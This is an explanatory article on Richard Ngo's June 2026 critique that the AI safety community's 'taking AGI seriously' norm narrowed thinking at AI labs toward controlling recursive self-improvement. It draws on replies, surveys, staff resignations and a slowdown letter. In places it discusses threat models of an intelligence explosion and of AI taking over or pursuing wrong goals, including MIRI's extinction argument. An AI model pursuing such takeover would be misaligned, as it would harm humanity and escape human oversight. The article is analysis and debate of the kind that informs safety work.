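# Richard Ngo's June 2026 argument that the AI safety community's focus on AGI narrows thinking at AI labs

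## What did Richard Ngo say in June 2026, and to whom?

Richard Ngo is an AI researcher and science-fiction writer. He worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models, and has been independent since late 2024. In June 2026 he published a long post on X (formerly Twitter) about how people who fear advanced AI think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and how that thinking has affected the companies trying to build it.

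AGI means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. There is no agreed test for it. Obsolete's *End of an Era* gives OpenAI's definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which doesn't specify the work, the humans or the cost.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI, and out

Ngo grew up in New Zealand and Vietnam and became interested in AI in high school, partly through LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning that hosted much of the early argument over dangerous AI. He studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, earned a master's in machine learning at Cambridge, and joined DeepMind in London as a research engineer. He described most of this in an interview with the physicist and podcaster Stephen Hsu in *Dreamers and Doomers*.

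At DeepMind, Ngo worked with Jan Leike on early forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour and later became a standard step in making chatbots. The experiments used simulated robots and mazes. Ngo told Hsu that very few people there worked on language, because the leadership believed that intelligence needed data from a body acting in a world. The company had a neuroscience team and a multi-agent team, and pursued several other approaches at the same time.

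He left DeepMind around 2020 and spent a year on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge, which he says was hardly a field at the time. He wanted to know what people meant by AGI and the basis for arguments that it might wipe out humanity. At DeepMind he had found that "everyone was more confused about this than I expected". He defines AGI on a sliding scale he calls t-AGI, which rates an AI by how long a stretch of human work it can match, from ten seconds up to a month or more. He also wrote a report arguing from first principles that AGI is a reason for concern. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Daniel Filan (2022) questioned him about that report and about his conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, on how hard it would be to give a superhuman AI the aims its makers intend.

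OpenAI hired Ngo in 2021. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted an in-house futurist and messaged him on Facebook; the two met fairly regularly afterwards. Ngo was free to choose his own questions, which he doubts would have been possible at DeepMind because of its emphasis on academic credentials. Many people at DeepMind might otherwise have been professors, whereas OpenAI's staff were weirder, more open to wacky ideas and generally closer to taking AGI seriously. The phrase "taking AGI seriously" is central to the June post, and Ngo also used it when describing the leaders of both companies to Hsu. He first called them thoughtful about AGI, then withdrew the word and called them focused.

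Ngo resigned from OpenAI on 13 November 2024. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported his message to colleagues that day. In it, he wrote that "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months" had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. Those twelve months had begun with the board dismissing Altman, who returned within days. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI and thought it was not ready, had left three weeks before Ngo. Ngo's message was milder. DatacenterDynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission* quoted him as writing that there was "no single main driver" for his decision. He wrote that the "making AGI" part of OpenAI's mission seemed well on track, but that he had found it much harder than he once thought to contribute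 to making AGI go well.

So in 2024 his complaint was about one half of the mission. He still thought AGI was the right thing to organise the work around, but by 2026 he had come to question that. In December 2025 he published *The Gentle Romance*, a collection of 22 stories about what advanced AI might do to minds and societies.

### The exchange with roon

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon and has a large following on X prompted Ngo's June post by writing that everything outside recursive self-improvement (RSI) feels like a distraction.

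RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. Derek Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, calls it "the ability of powerful models to build ever-more powerful AI". If each improvement made the next one come sooner, AI ability would rise very fast, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion. Someone who expects that within a few years, and who works at a company that might start it, has an obvious reason to feel as roon does. If it happened, whoever steered the process would decide almost everything else, and slower work would hardly matter.

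Ngo's reply was two words long: "imagination issue". Then, around 18 June, he posted the long text.

Ngo argued that the AI safety community has made "taking AGI seriously" a test of whether a person is serious and good. He said that, as a result, people at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind cannot imagine any strategy except controlling recursive self-improvement (RSI).

This argument holds only if thinking at the labs has narrowed, the safety community sped up the race it feared, the future does not depend on one process, and most forecasts of AGI are too vague to plan by. Ngo asserts all four, but some could be right while others are wrong.

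Ngo's vocabulary comes from the same circles as the people he criticises. A memeplex is a set of memes that spread together and support one another. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in 1976 for a piece of culture that is copied from mind to mind. Calling a body of opinion a memeplex raises the question of why it spreads. That is a fair question about any movement, but the answer does not settle whether the opinions are true.

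Hyperstition, a term British cultural theorists coined in the 1990s, is a belief that helps make itself true by changing what people do. For example, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by prompting customers to withdraw their money. The charge that safety advocates hastened the race to AGI rests on the same idea, that if they warn loudly enough that AGI is near and will decide everything, some listeners will try to build it first.

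The "one ring" comes from Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. It gives its owner mastery over the other rings of power, it corrupts even those who want to use it for good, and the heroes' task is to destroy it. Ngo uses it to describe control of RSI when people see that control as the one thing that decides the future. Calling it the "one ring" implies an accusation that the plainer phrase doesn't, because in the novel the decent people who want to take up the ring are making the worst mistake they could.

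Ngo has made a related complaint about stories in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a running thread of notes on LessWrong. He pointed out that the heroes of "rationalist fiction", the novels that LessWrong's circle writes and reads, tend to win by gaining the power to design a new world order from scratch. Their writers mostly present this as a happy ending. He thought Hollywood was more squeamish. As he understood the Avengers films, the heroes get a device with godlike powers, use it to undo the villain's damage, and then destroy it. He added that if a lot of Marxist fiction from the 1800s had always ended in a communist revolution, one would find that similarly ominous.

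One reader answered that Ngo had cause and effect backwards. The reader said the authors expect a few giant armies of superintelligent AIs to transform the planet and give enormous power to anyone who controls them, so they write analogies for that situation. On that view, the analogies reflect a forecast rather than a failure of imagination, and people should argue about whether the forecast is good. Ngo replied that he was disputing the happy endings. He expected that the same authors would have found the ending scary if the same power had gone to a random person off the street.

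### Who read it

A day after Ngo posted it, the text had about 102,000 views, 740 likes and 395 bookmarks. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people will have read it to the end. It had more than half as many bookmarks as likes, which suggests that a fair number of people meant to come back to it. It reached many people for an argument about the culture of three companies and one movement, though few by the standards of X as a whole.

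Leo Gao, an alignment researcher known for work at OpenAI, objected to the argument. Susan Zhang, who helped build Meta's open language model OPT, also responded, as did Beff, the best-known account of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible and regards the safety community as an obstacle. These people have little in common, so their responses are better evidence that the post spread widely than that many readers agreed with it. The aggregator Digg, which reproduced the text, used a machine to score 25 of the comments, but so few comments, from people who chose to reply, are a poor measure of opinion.

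Ngo was writing about people he knows well. The AI safety community is a loose term for the researchers, funders, forums and organisations that work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of them have roots in LessWrong or in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. In comments on the EA Forum, Ngo counts himself among the long-time members who have now disengaged; he joined over a decade ago. He is less severe there than his June thesis might suggest. He writes that a bunch of the safety movement's actions have backfired and a bunch have succeeded. He compares the movement to an adolescent organism, for which the lessons may matter more than the results so far.

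Ngo also made an earlier version of his point about tests of goodness in the forum comments. He complains that effective altruists constantly choose allies by whether they are "value-aligned", yet Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder whom a US jury convicted of fraud, may well have been extremely value-aligned with most of the movement's stated principles. Ngo thinks Bankman-Fried lacked the background ethics of ordinary society, which the movement took for granted and did not check.

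In the same comments, Ngo calls Anthropic "implicitly" the cultural, financial and leadership centre of EA, and thinks it very plausible that the rest of the movement will mainly become a recruiting pipeline for the company. This is an impression he hasn't measured. But if it is even roughly right, the safety community and at least one frontier lab now overlap so much that criticising one means criticising the other, so it makes sense that he addressed both in one post.

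His own standing among these people is uneasy. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, once invited him as an expert guest to a fundraising dinner for traders in Hong Kong, but withdrew the invitation after he told its staff he was sceptical of some of the policy groups they recommended. Ngo first acknowledged that this might be normal in philanthropy. On reflection, he wanted to hold AI safety organisations to a higher standard, because many small exclusions like this together give funders a distorted picture.

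Ngo says that in the summer of 2026 the alignment research organisation Resolution withdrew its offer of a post as a staff research scientist because of his publicly expressed political opinions. He had sent its leaders his own politics curriculum, which includes racial IQ differences and "anti-white racism" among its topics, alongside a good deal of ordinary rationalist writing. One leader was more concerned about his posts on X, and feared that academics new to the field would not want to join. Some commenters on LessWrong found his attitudes distasteful and the decision sound, while others saw a failure of intellectual courage. Ngo argued in his defence that intellectual taboos have done far more harm than most people expected, and that AI strategy is entangled with the subjects people avoid. The dispute has no bearing on whether he is right about the labs, but it does affect who is willing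 to listen to him.

Later in the year he returned to the theme of the June post on LessWrong. He wrote that a large part of the safety community is now preparing for an intelligence explosion within a few years, whereas he expected no superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) within eight years. In the replies he described a possible remedy for the imagination issue. He planned to list some wild capabilities, such as an AI that can get rid of a mountain within a week or design a tree that launches itself into space, and to encourage people to work out the steps to each without falling back on "RSI will take care of it".

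Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also left OpenAI in 2024, strongly disagreed and was dismayed at how many people seemed to agree with Ngo. That dismay is better evidence that Ngo's view has a following than the likes on X are. Gao's reply was more mixed. Gao still thought the shortest timelines, or forecasts of when AGI will arrive, were too short, but had moved a personal estimate from about 2035 to 2031 over the past year, mainly because AI had taken over nearly all of the coding Gao used to do by hand. Gao agreed that some people should do work that does not assume RSI soon, since coordination might still provide extra time and someone should be ready to use it, but wrote that, given how coding was going, "it also feels like cope to ignore this".

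## How does the argument work, and where is it weak?

Ngo wrote the June post as a diagnosis. Most of it describes how a belief takes hold of people and what it does to them afterwards, and much less of it argues that the belief is wrong. Written out as steps, it runs like this:

1. The AI safety community made "taking AGI seriously" something a person had to do to count as serious and good.
2. People who accept this come to see the whole future as passing through the control of RSI.
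3. So even people who fear an AI takeover can think only of taking control themselves, by building the AI at a company or by governing those who build it.
4. They recruit others, since making people take AGI seriously seems to them a good deed, and they have products and graphs to persuade with.
5. They expect AGI soon, and the shortage of time becomes their reason not to reconsider.

Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* quoted two passages from the post that week. In them, Ngo described the memeplex as having "an escalating life-cycle". He wrote that it "infects" people through the story that taking AGI seriously makes them good, and "then it shuts off their imagination". He placed many people at Anthropic inside the memeplex, along with some at OpenAI and a few at DeepMind.

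The newsletter ran these passages among reactions to the loss of Fable, an Anthropic model that had gone offline a week earlier when the US government put export controls on it. In the same round-up, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, complained that AI companies pose as "merely stoic observers of an unavoidable dystopian future". Newport is outside the safety community, and his complaint is close to Ngo's view that people are talking as if they had no choice when they do.

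Ngo concedes that AI will become far more capable. This separates him from critics who think the companies are selling hype, but it also limits what he can conclude. In a LessWrong thread he started later in the year, Ngo predicted that AI would move fast enough for people with short timelines to feel vindicated, even without superintelligence. One commenter doubted that the difference would matter. A robot revolution could happen, the commenter argued, even if AI never met the strict definition of superintelligence because humans stayed ahead at a few skills, such as knowing what it is like to be human. Chimpanzees may still beat humans at judging the distance between branches, the commenter wrote, but humans are better in the ways that count. Ngo answered that he meant a world that feels crazy without superintelligence, with more of the change in the physical world and less in AI research,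 rather than "gotcha" exceptions.

Someone who accepts Ngo's whole forecast can still worry a great deal about who controls AI, because AI well short of superintelligence could help a company or a government seize power. Ngo disagrees with roon only about whether everything depends on one process.

### From "RSI decides everything" to "we must control it"

The weakest step in the argument is the move from seeing RSI as decisive to wanting to control it. A person can believe that one thing will settle the future and conclude that nobody should have it. In *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring really is decisive, and Gandalf and Elrond discuss several alternatives to using it, reject them for stated reasons, and still refuse to use it.

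The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, holds roughly this position. Writing for MIRI in *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence will very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building it with anything like current methods is human extinction. To show how quickly AI can overtake people, they write that in Go it went within a year from never having won a match against even the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. They would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. They take AGI very seriously, yet their remedy is aggressive government action, and MIRI wants governments to stop development altogether.

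Nate Soares, who also co-wrote *The Problem*, appears in Transformer's round-up too. He was not replying to Ngo, but his complaint about the labs is nearly the reverse of Ngo's. He says company leaders who believe AI is dangerous "should visibly act like it" but haven't done so.

Ngo could answer that the post counts governance as a way of taking control. Enforcing a worldwide ban would take a great deal of power, and whoever held that power would have something like the ring. This is a fair worry about bans. But if building RSI, regulating it and forbidding it all count as "controlling" it, then so does almost any deliberate response, and the claim that people can think only of control is true by definition. To make a substantial claim about the labs, Ngo needs a narrower meaning of control, such as reaching RSI first. MIRI is a counterexample to that narrower claim, since its staff share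 the belief and reject the strategy.

Narrow thinking also has other explanations. In *robo's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong, robo (2024) described the "Big Stupid" of people worried about AI between 2013 and 2023. They asked how to stop people from building dangerous AI, and answered by researching how to build AI. Asking governments to make building dangerous AI illegal seemed "gauche" to them. robo imagined a moment when 40% of the public believed that AI could take over, perhaps because another 1% of people were losing their jobs every month. Almost no posts on LessWrong discussed what governments should do then.

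Ngo and robo agree that the community considered too few strategies, but robo wants more of the government action that Ngo treats as part of the fixation. A simpler cause, which robo suggests, is that a community of programmers chose a programmer's solution, and that could happen without any test of goodness. Money may also be a cause. A company that sells AI for writing software, and employs people who write software all day, would probably try to automate its own research even if nobody there had read LessWrong. Thompson asked in September why people at the labs are building something they think could destroy the world, and whether misconceptions about AI and about China play a part. Ngo's post offers one of several possible answers.

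### Four kinds of claim

The five steps contain psychological, historical, technical and strategic claims, and evidence for one kind does little to support the others.

The psychological claim is that treating AGI as a test of character narrows people's thinking. A researcher could test this by comparing people who have similar timelines but belong to different social circles. If engineers with no ties to the safety community also think only about RSI once they expect it within three years, the forecast is narrowing their thinking and the moral test adds little. Ngo's "many", "some" and "few" also imply that staff at Anthropic should consider fewer strategies than staff at DeepMind, which a researcher could check. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the companies also differ in age, size and products.

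Whether the safety community drew more people into the race is a historical question. Researchers can use letters, funding records and the founders' own accounts to trace who persuaded whom, but they would have to infer how fast the companies would have moved if nobody had warned them.

The importance of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a technical question, and the relevant evidence includes how much AI speeds up AI research and whether chip shortages or slow experiments hold that research back. Whether "AGI" is defined well enough to forecast is also a technical question. Anthropic's culture is not evidence about either question.

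To support the strategic claim that people should be doing something else, Ngo needs to offer an alternative that would work, or at least good grounds for thinking that attempts to control RSI make matters worse. The post's account of how people stopped looking for alternatives doesn't show that good ones exist.

One of these claims could be true and the other false. Lab employees might be as narrow-minded as Ngo thinks but right, by luck, that RSI decides everything, or they might be open-minded but wrong about RSI.

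### Explaining the believer

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. For example, many people believe that smoking causes cancer because everyone around them believes it and doubting it is slightly disreputable, but the belief is still true.

How a belief spreads can still affect how much weight to give the people who hold it. If lab employees would call RSI decisive whether or not it was, hundreds of them saying so is weak evidence that it is. If Ngo's account is correct, it is a reason to give less weight to the number of people at Anthropic who hold this belief, but not to the arguments they make for it.

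Ngo also has a separate case against the technical belief itself. In a transcribed conversation long before the June post, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about recursive self-improvement (RSI), and Ngo claimed that Yudkowsky's early writing on it had the wrong focus. Someone who has first given reasons to think a belief is false can reasonably go on to ask why so many people hold it, but people who read only the June post saw Ngo's answer to that question without the earlier reasons.

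The essay *Varieties of Doom* independently supports Ngo's claim that the test of seriousness exists. It objects to the use of "doom" for a range of outcomes, some milder than death and some worse. It reports that people have defended this usage as a handy way to find out whether someone takes the risk from AI seriously at all, and complains that it has become a "rhetorical cudgel". But two complaints aren't enough to establish how common the test is or how it affects the people who pass it.

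Such a test might also have started innocently. In another discussion on LessWrong, Ngo remarked that rationalists spent years trying to promote AGI as an important trend, while academics were very good at ignoring weird people saying weird things. When most experts dismiss a subject without looking at it, asking whether someone takes it seriously is a quick way to find the few who have looked. The same question does more harm once the subject is famous and the companies working on it are rich, because many people then have a motive to say yes.

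A harder problem is that Ngo's theory explains disagreement by the state of mind of whoever disagrees. In the same way, psychoanalysts could once describe a patient's rejection of a diagnosis as resistance. Ngo attributed roon's remark to a lack of imagination, but someone who had studied ten alternatives and found them all hopeless might have written the same sentence.

One way to tell these people apart is to ask lab employees to describe an alternative strategy well enough for its supporters to recognise it, and then to say why it fails. Ngo's planned exercise, in which people work out the steps towards some wild capability, could also serve as a test. If people do it carefully and still conclude that RSI would come first, a lack of imagination doesn't explain their view. Ngo would have to agree in advance to accept that result.

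Explanations of this kind are also easy to come up with, and every side has some. *ASI existential risk*, an essay on why well-informed people disagree so strongly about superintelligence, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen saying that the fear of extinction "has all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". It also describes the common claims that worried people want publicity or money for their non-profits and that sceptics want to get rich from AGI. The essay calls these explanations "too glib", partly because many prominent people who worry about extinction are making large financial sacrifices. Ngo's version is kinder than Andreessen's, because the believers he describes mean well. But a hostile reader could attribute Ngo's own views to his having left OpenAI and drifted away from effective altruism, and that argument would be no better than his.

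### Leo Gao's objection

According to Digg's summary of the replies to the June post, Gao objected that concern about AGI is still essential. By itself, that objection doesn't address much of what Ngo wrote. Ngo accepts that AI will become far more capable, and concern about AGI could be essential and still crowd out other concerns.

In a later reply to Ngo on LessWrong, Gao explains why Gao had expected AI to take over programming more slowly than it did. Gao used to be very pessimistic about AI's ability to code, and was sceptical of people who claimed that a model ran all their experiments. Gao now considers this a mistake and attributes much of it to feelings, because programming was "a large source of meaning for me as a person" and Gao disliked admitting that it was ending. As a relatively good engineer, Gao could also avoid relying on AI for longer than most.

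Like Ngo's explanation, this one traces beliefs about AI progress to feelings, but here the feelings made Gao slower to believe in rapid progress. Seeing the work disappear changed Gao's mind, regardless of what the safety community thought of people who took AGI seriously. This is one person's account, but it describes a route to shorter timelines that the June post leaves out.

One commenter who replied to Gao doubted that Ngo wanted anyone to ignore the automation of coding, but thought its connection to AGI was weaker than people assume. The commenter's reason was that "coding automation" covers a huge range of tasks, and which of them AI takes over may determine how quickly RSI goes, or whether it happens at all. Another commenter instead expected RSI very soon, because researchers now have to tell a model very little to get better research from it than they would have done alone, and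 the amount is still falling.

The best support for Ngo in the thread came from someone who shares much of the forecast he attacks. This commenter has worked since 2022 on getting AI to do alignment research, partly because of short timelines, and still gives them considerable weight. But the commenter wrote that many people who argue for short timelines "have collapsed into lazy thinking". By this account, they rely on models continuing to improve and longer forecasts continuing to fail, and say little about where today's abilities come from or how those would lead to recursive self-improvement. Ngo called this habit "singularity as curiosity stopper". This version of his complaint is easier to defend than the one he made in June, because anyone can check an argument for missing steps without knowing who is trying to be a good person.

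### A belief that has come true

Even if Ngo is right that the safety community helped to start the race it feared, it doesn't follow that people should now stop believing in the race. If warnings about AGI brought in rival companies, those companies exist in 2026 and any plan has to allow for them. Similarly, a depositor may be right that a bank run began with a baseless rumour, but will still lose money by staying at home.

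The history matters for what people do next. Bank runs became much rarer when governments began to insure deposits, because customers no longer had to worry that others would panic and withdraw their money. A race that continues because each company expects the others to race might similarly slow if the companies had good reason to change their expectations together. In that case, it would be a mistake to treat the race as inevitable, and Ngo's charge of poor imagination would have some merit.

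Hyperstition may explain why companies are attempting RSI, since belief can persuade investors to pay for data centres and talented people to spend their careers on automating AI research. But belief cannot make an AI good at research if the method doesn't work.

### When a narrow focus is right

If one event will decide the outcome, it makes sense to think about little else. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the event is and how much anyone can do about it. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors interact.

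Take a community of 100 people. With probability *p*, RSI decides the outcome and only work on steering it matters. Otherwise, only other work matters. If all 100 people worked on steering RSI, and RSI did turn out to be decisive, they would raise the chance of a good outcome by *a* percentage points. If all 100 did other work, and RSI turned out not to be decisive, they would raise it by *b* points. The first few people on a problem usually achieve more than the last few, so let the gain grow with the square root of the share of people: a quarter of them achieve half of the full gain. With a share *x* working on RSI, the expected gain is

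*p* · *a* · √*x* + (1 − *p*) · *b* · √(1 − *x*)

At the best split, moving one more person in either direction makes no difference to the total. This gives

*x* / (1 − *x*) = [ *p* · *a* / ((1 − *p*) · *b*) ]²

| Chance that RSI decides the outcome (*p*) | Full gain from steering RSI (*a*) | Full gain from other work (*b*) | Best number of people on RSI | Expected gain lost if all 100 work on RSI |
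|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 points | 10 points | 99 | under 1% |
| 50% | 10 points | 10 points | 50 | 29% |
| 20% | 10 points | 10 points | 6 | 76% |
| 90% | 1 point | 10 points | 45 | 33% |
| 20% | 10 points | 2 points | 61 | 22% |

Someone who is 90% sure about RSI, and thinks both kinds of work are equally effective, should put nearly everyone on it. Thinking up alternatives would gain that person almost nothing. But if RSI is just as likely and ten times harder to influence, fewer than half the people should work on it. This result helps Ngo, because he could use it to argue with roon without disputing that RSI is coming. The bottom row favours his opponents. There, RSI probably won't decide the outcome, but most people should still work on it because other work achieves so little.

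Many people in the safety community also fear that RSI would end in extinction, which is far worse than most things that could go wrong without it. If a point gained on RSI is worth ten times as much as a point gained elsewhere, the best number of people to put on RSI in the 20% row with equal gains rises from 6 to 86. A narrow focus can therefore be reasonable even for people who think RSI is unlikely to be decisive, and Ngo cannot answer them only by questioning its probability. The result also depends on diminishing returns. If the hundredth person achieved as much as the first, it would be best to put everyone on whichever side had the larger expected gain.

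Ngo would dispute two further assumptions in the example. The first is that work on steering RSI helps. If such work mainly speeds up the race, *a* is negative and nobody should do it, however likely RSI is. The second is that *p* is fixed. If belief in RSI is self-fulfilling, *p* would rise as more people joined in.

Individuals face an easier question than the community does, because they only have to decide where one more person would be most useful. If 95 of the 100 already work on RSI and the best number is 50, the next person should do something else, even if there is a 50% chance that RSI decides everything. TsviBT, a LessWrong commenter who has long argued against confident short timelines, made a similar complaint in Ngo's thread. TsviBT wrote that people are more confident than their evidence allows, and so put too little effort into work that would take a long time to produce results.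 TsviBT also reported having several times challenged people who are confident in short timelines to a public debate, and finding almost nobody willing. Another reader then offered to argue the other side as devil's advocate.

In the last step of Ngo's argument, short timelines become the reason not to reconsider. That reason looks like a weak defence of the labs, even if the timelines are right. If a team expects AGI in three years, taking a month to ask whether it has the right plan would use less than 3% of its remaining time. With three months left, it would use a third, and pressing on might be better.

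## Has the focus on AGI narrowed thinking at the labs?

Two months before Ngo compared control of RSI to Tolkien's ring, Sam Altman used the same image about his own industry. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house in April 2026, hurting nobody, Altman wrote a blog post that tried, among other things, to explain why there had been so much "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. He wrote that once people see AGI, they can't unsee it. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quoted him as saying that this "makes people do crazy things". The ring stood for the "totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", rather than AGI itself.

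Altman's remedy, quoted in The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". He thought the two obvious ways to do that were to give individuals more power and to keep democratic institutions in control.

Altman's "totalizing philosophy" closely resembles Ngo's memeplex. But Altman was explaining quarrels among the people who run AI companies, in which he had taken a side. In the same post he said he was proud of resisting Elon Musk's push for control of OpenAI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* questioned his promise to work within the democratic process, citing a case in Illinois as an example of a company writing rules to limit its own accountability. The post is good evidence that the wish to control AGI strongly influences some of the industry's leaders, but poor evidence of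 what a typical OpenAI engineer can imagine.

Altman made a more revealing remark in July, when he said that, for the first time in more than a decade, he had thought about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has existed for about that long. He can't have meant it quite literally, since he had published a post called "The Gentle Singularity" a year earlier. Still, the remark is odd coming from the head of OpenAI, and it fits Ngo's complaint.

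### Why staff build what they fear

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which Thompson writes he joined for its safety reputation. His resignation post drew more than 100 million views within a day. Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

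That is nearly the third step of Ngo's argument, in which people who fear an AI takeover can think only of taking control themselves. It comes from someone who had worked among these people until that week. It also fits Ngo's estimate that the memeplex influences many people at Anthropic and only some at OpenAI.

Two of Coxon's colleagues backed parts of his account in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted Marks as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

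The fear of less responsible competitors is a real argument, and a person could arrive at it after considering many others. But Ngo could point out that if the staff of three companies each believe theirs is the most responsible, at least two of the three are wrong, and all of them will race anyway.

Thompson was struck by how little the warnings seemed to affect the work. Lab leaders publish essays asking for a slowdown and then go back to building more powerful AI. He imagined a later species reading these essays and concluding that the people who wrote them had been "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice". Ngo would probably agree. But what people do is an unreliable guide to which options they have thought of. They often carry on with work they doubt because they like the salary or their colleagues, or because they expect someone else to do it if they leave.

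Other evidence suggests that many of them have thought of slowing down. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. When akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on 28 July, it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google follow Ngo's order. Google is by far the largest of these companies, so the gap per employee must be wider than the raw numbers suggest.

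The letter complicates Ngo's argument, however, because its signatories take RSI very seriously and want the ability to hold it back. They include roon, whose remark about distractions prompted Ngo's post, Leo Gao, who objected to the post, and Coxon. Ngo can reply that slowing RSI is still a way of controlling it, but only in the wide sense of "control". If he means that lab staff can imagine only getting to RSI first, the letter is evidence against him, since more than a thousand of them signed it.

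By November the disagreement inside the companies had sharpened. Drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

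People who argue about whether to release, withhold, repair or stop can still think of alternatives, but all of those options concern the next frontier model. None of Mills' sources seems to have suggested that the companies should turn to different work. Anonymous sources who talk to a reporter about safety are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so their number is weak evidence of how common their views are.

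### How much the safety field agrees

If the safety community narrowed thinking at the labs, its own thinking ought to be fairly uniform. Euan McLean had already tested this in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts, including Ngo, between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviews asked what the first human-level AI would look like, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential), how the field might prevent it, and what mistakes the field had made.

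The answers varied more than McLean expected. Seven people thought human-level AI would be roughly a larger language model with some additions, and four expected something quite different. Seven at least partly accepted the standard story, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Four thought progress would likely become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Not every topic came up in every interview, so the rest of the 17 people did not necessarily disagree.

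When McLean asked how the field might prevent a disaster, people mostly named technical solutions, spreading a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a better basic science of AI. Building the most powerful AI first was not among the main answers. The mistakes they named included being too insular, not thinking independently enough, and supporting the leading AGI companies, which had led to race dynamics. So people inside the field were already making Ngo's criticisms two years before his post, although there was no consensus on any of them.

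McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so the sample was probably more varied in its views than the field was. It also included nobody from MIRI, which several interviewees criticised. All the main questions were about human-level AI and catastrophe, and people can disagree about every one of them while still sharing the belief Ngo is attacking, that this is the subject that matters.

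Some effective altruists describe their own branch of the field this way. They say its sub-schools differ over whether AI will kill everyone or only push people aside, and over whether language models will lead to AGI at all. People move between these positions when new evidence arrives, but few leave the larger view that AGI is near and everything else is secondary. These critics say that believers tend to treat anyone who doubts this view as ignorant of the arguments, bad at reasoning, wicked, or too frightened to face the truth. They explain the uniformity mainly by selection. The field attracts people who already feel the urgency. Those people become senior, set the research agenda and award the grants, and newcomers adopt their views.

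This account rests on impressions from conversations, and others in the movement dispute it. One objection is that AI safety is much bigger than its effective altruist branch. People who attend the field's academic conferences often claim only that catastrophe is likely enough to be worth working on, and they also worry about war, inequality and climate. Another objection is that people who work on policy have to think about concrete harms and constantly talk to outsiders. The critics accepted the first objection and limited their claim to effective altruists. They replied to the second that a policy researcher can describe the path to a disaster in great detail and still merely assume that AGI is central to it.

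More recent figures partly support each side. Before a 2026 summit on existential risk, 59 of the leaders and thinkers who planned to attend gave their views. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. They agreed much more closely on timing, with the middle half giving a date between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, which counts against the claim that the community can think only of seizing it. Some critics complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, and one guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety.

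The field's research priorities are fairly practical. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists in AI reliability and security scored research topics by multiplying importance by tractability. Forecasting AI capabilities scored highest, and six of the top ten topics were about testing models for dangerous abilities. Research on how many AI systems interact also scored consistently well. Most of this work would also be useful to people who aren't trying to win an AI race.

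### Lab researchers and everyone else

The most direct evidence on people at the labs comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. All but two were comfortable talking about an intelligence explosion as its natural consequence, though they disagreed about how soon and how fast it would come. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier labs.

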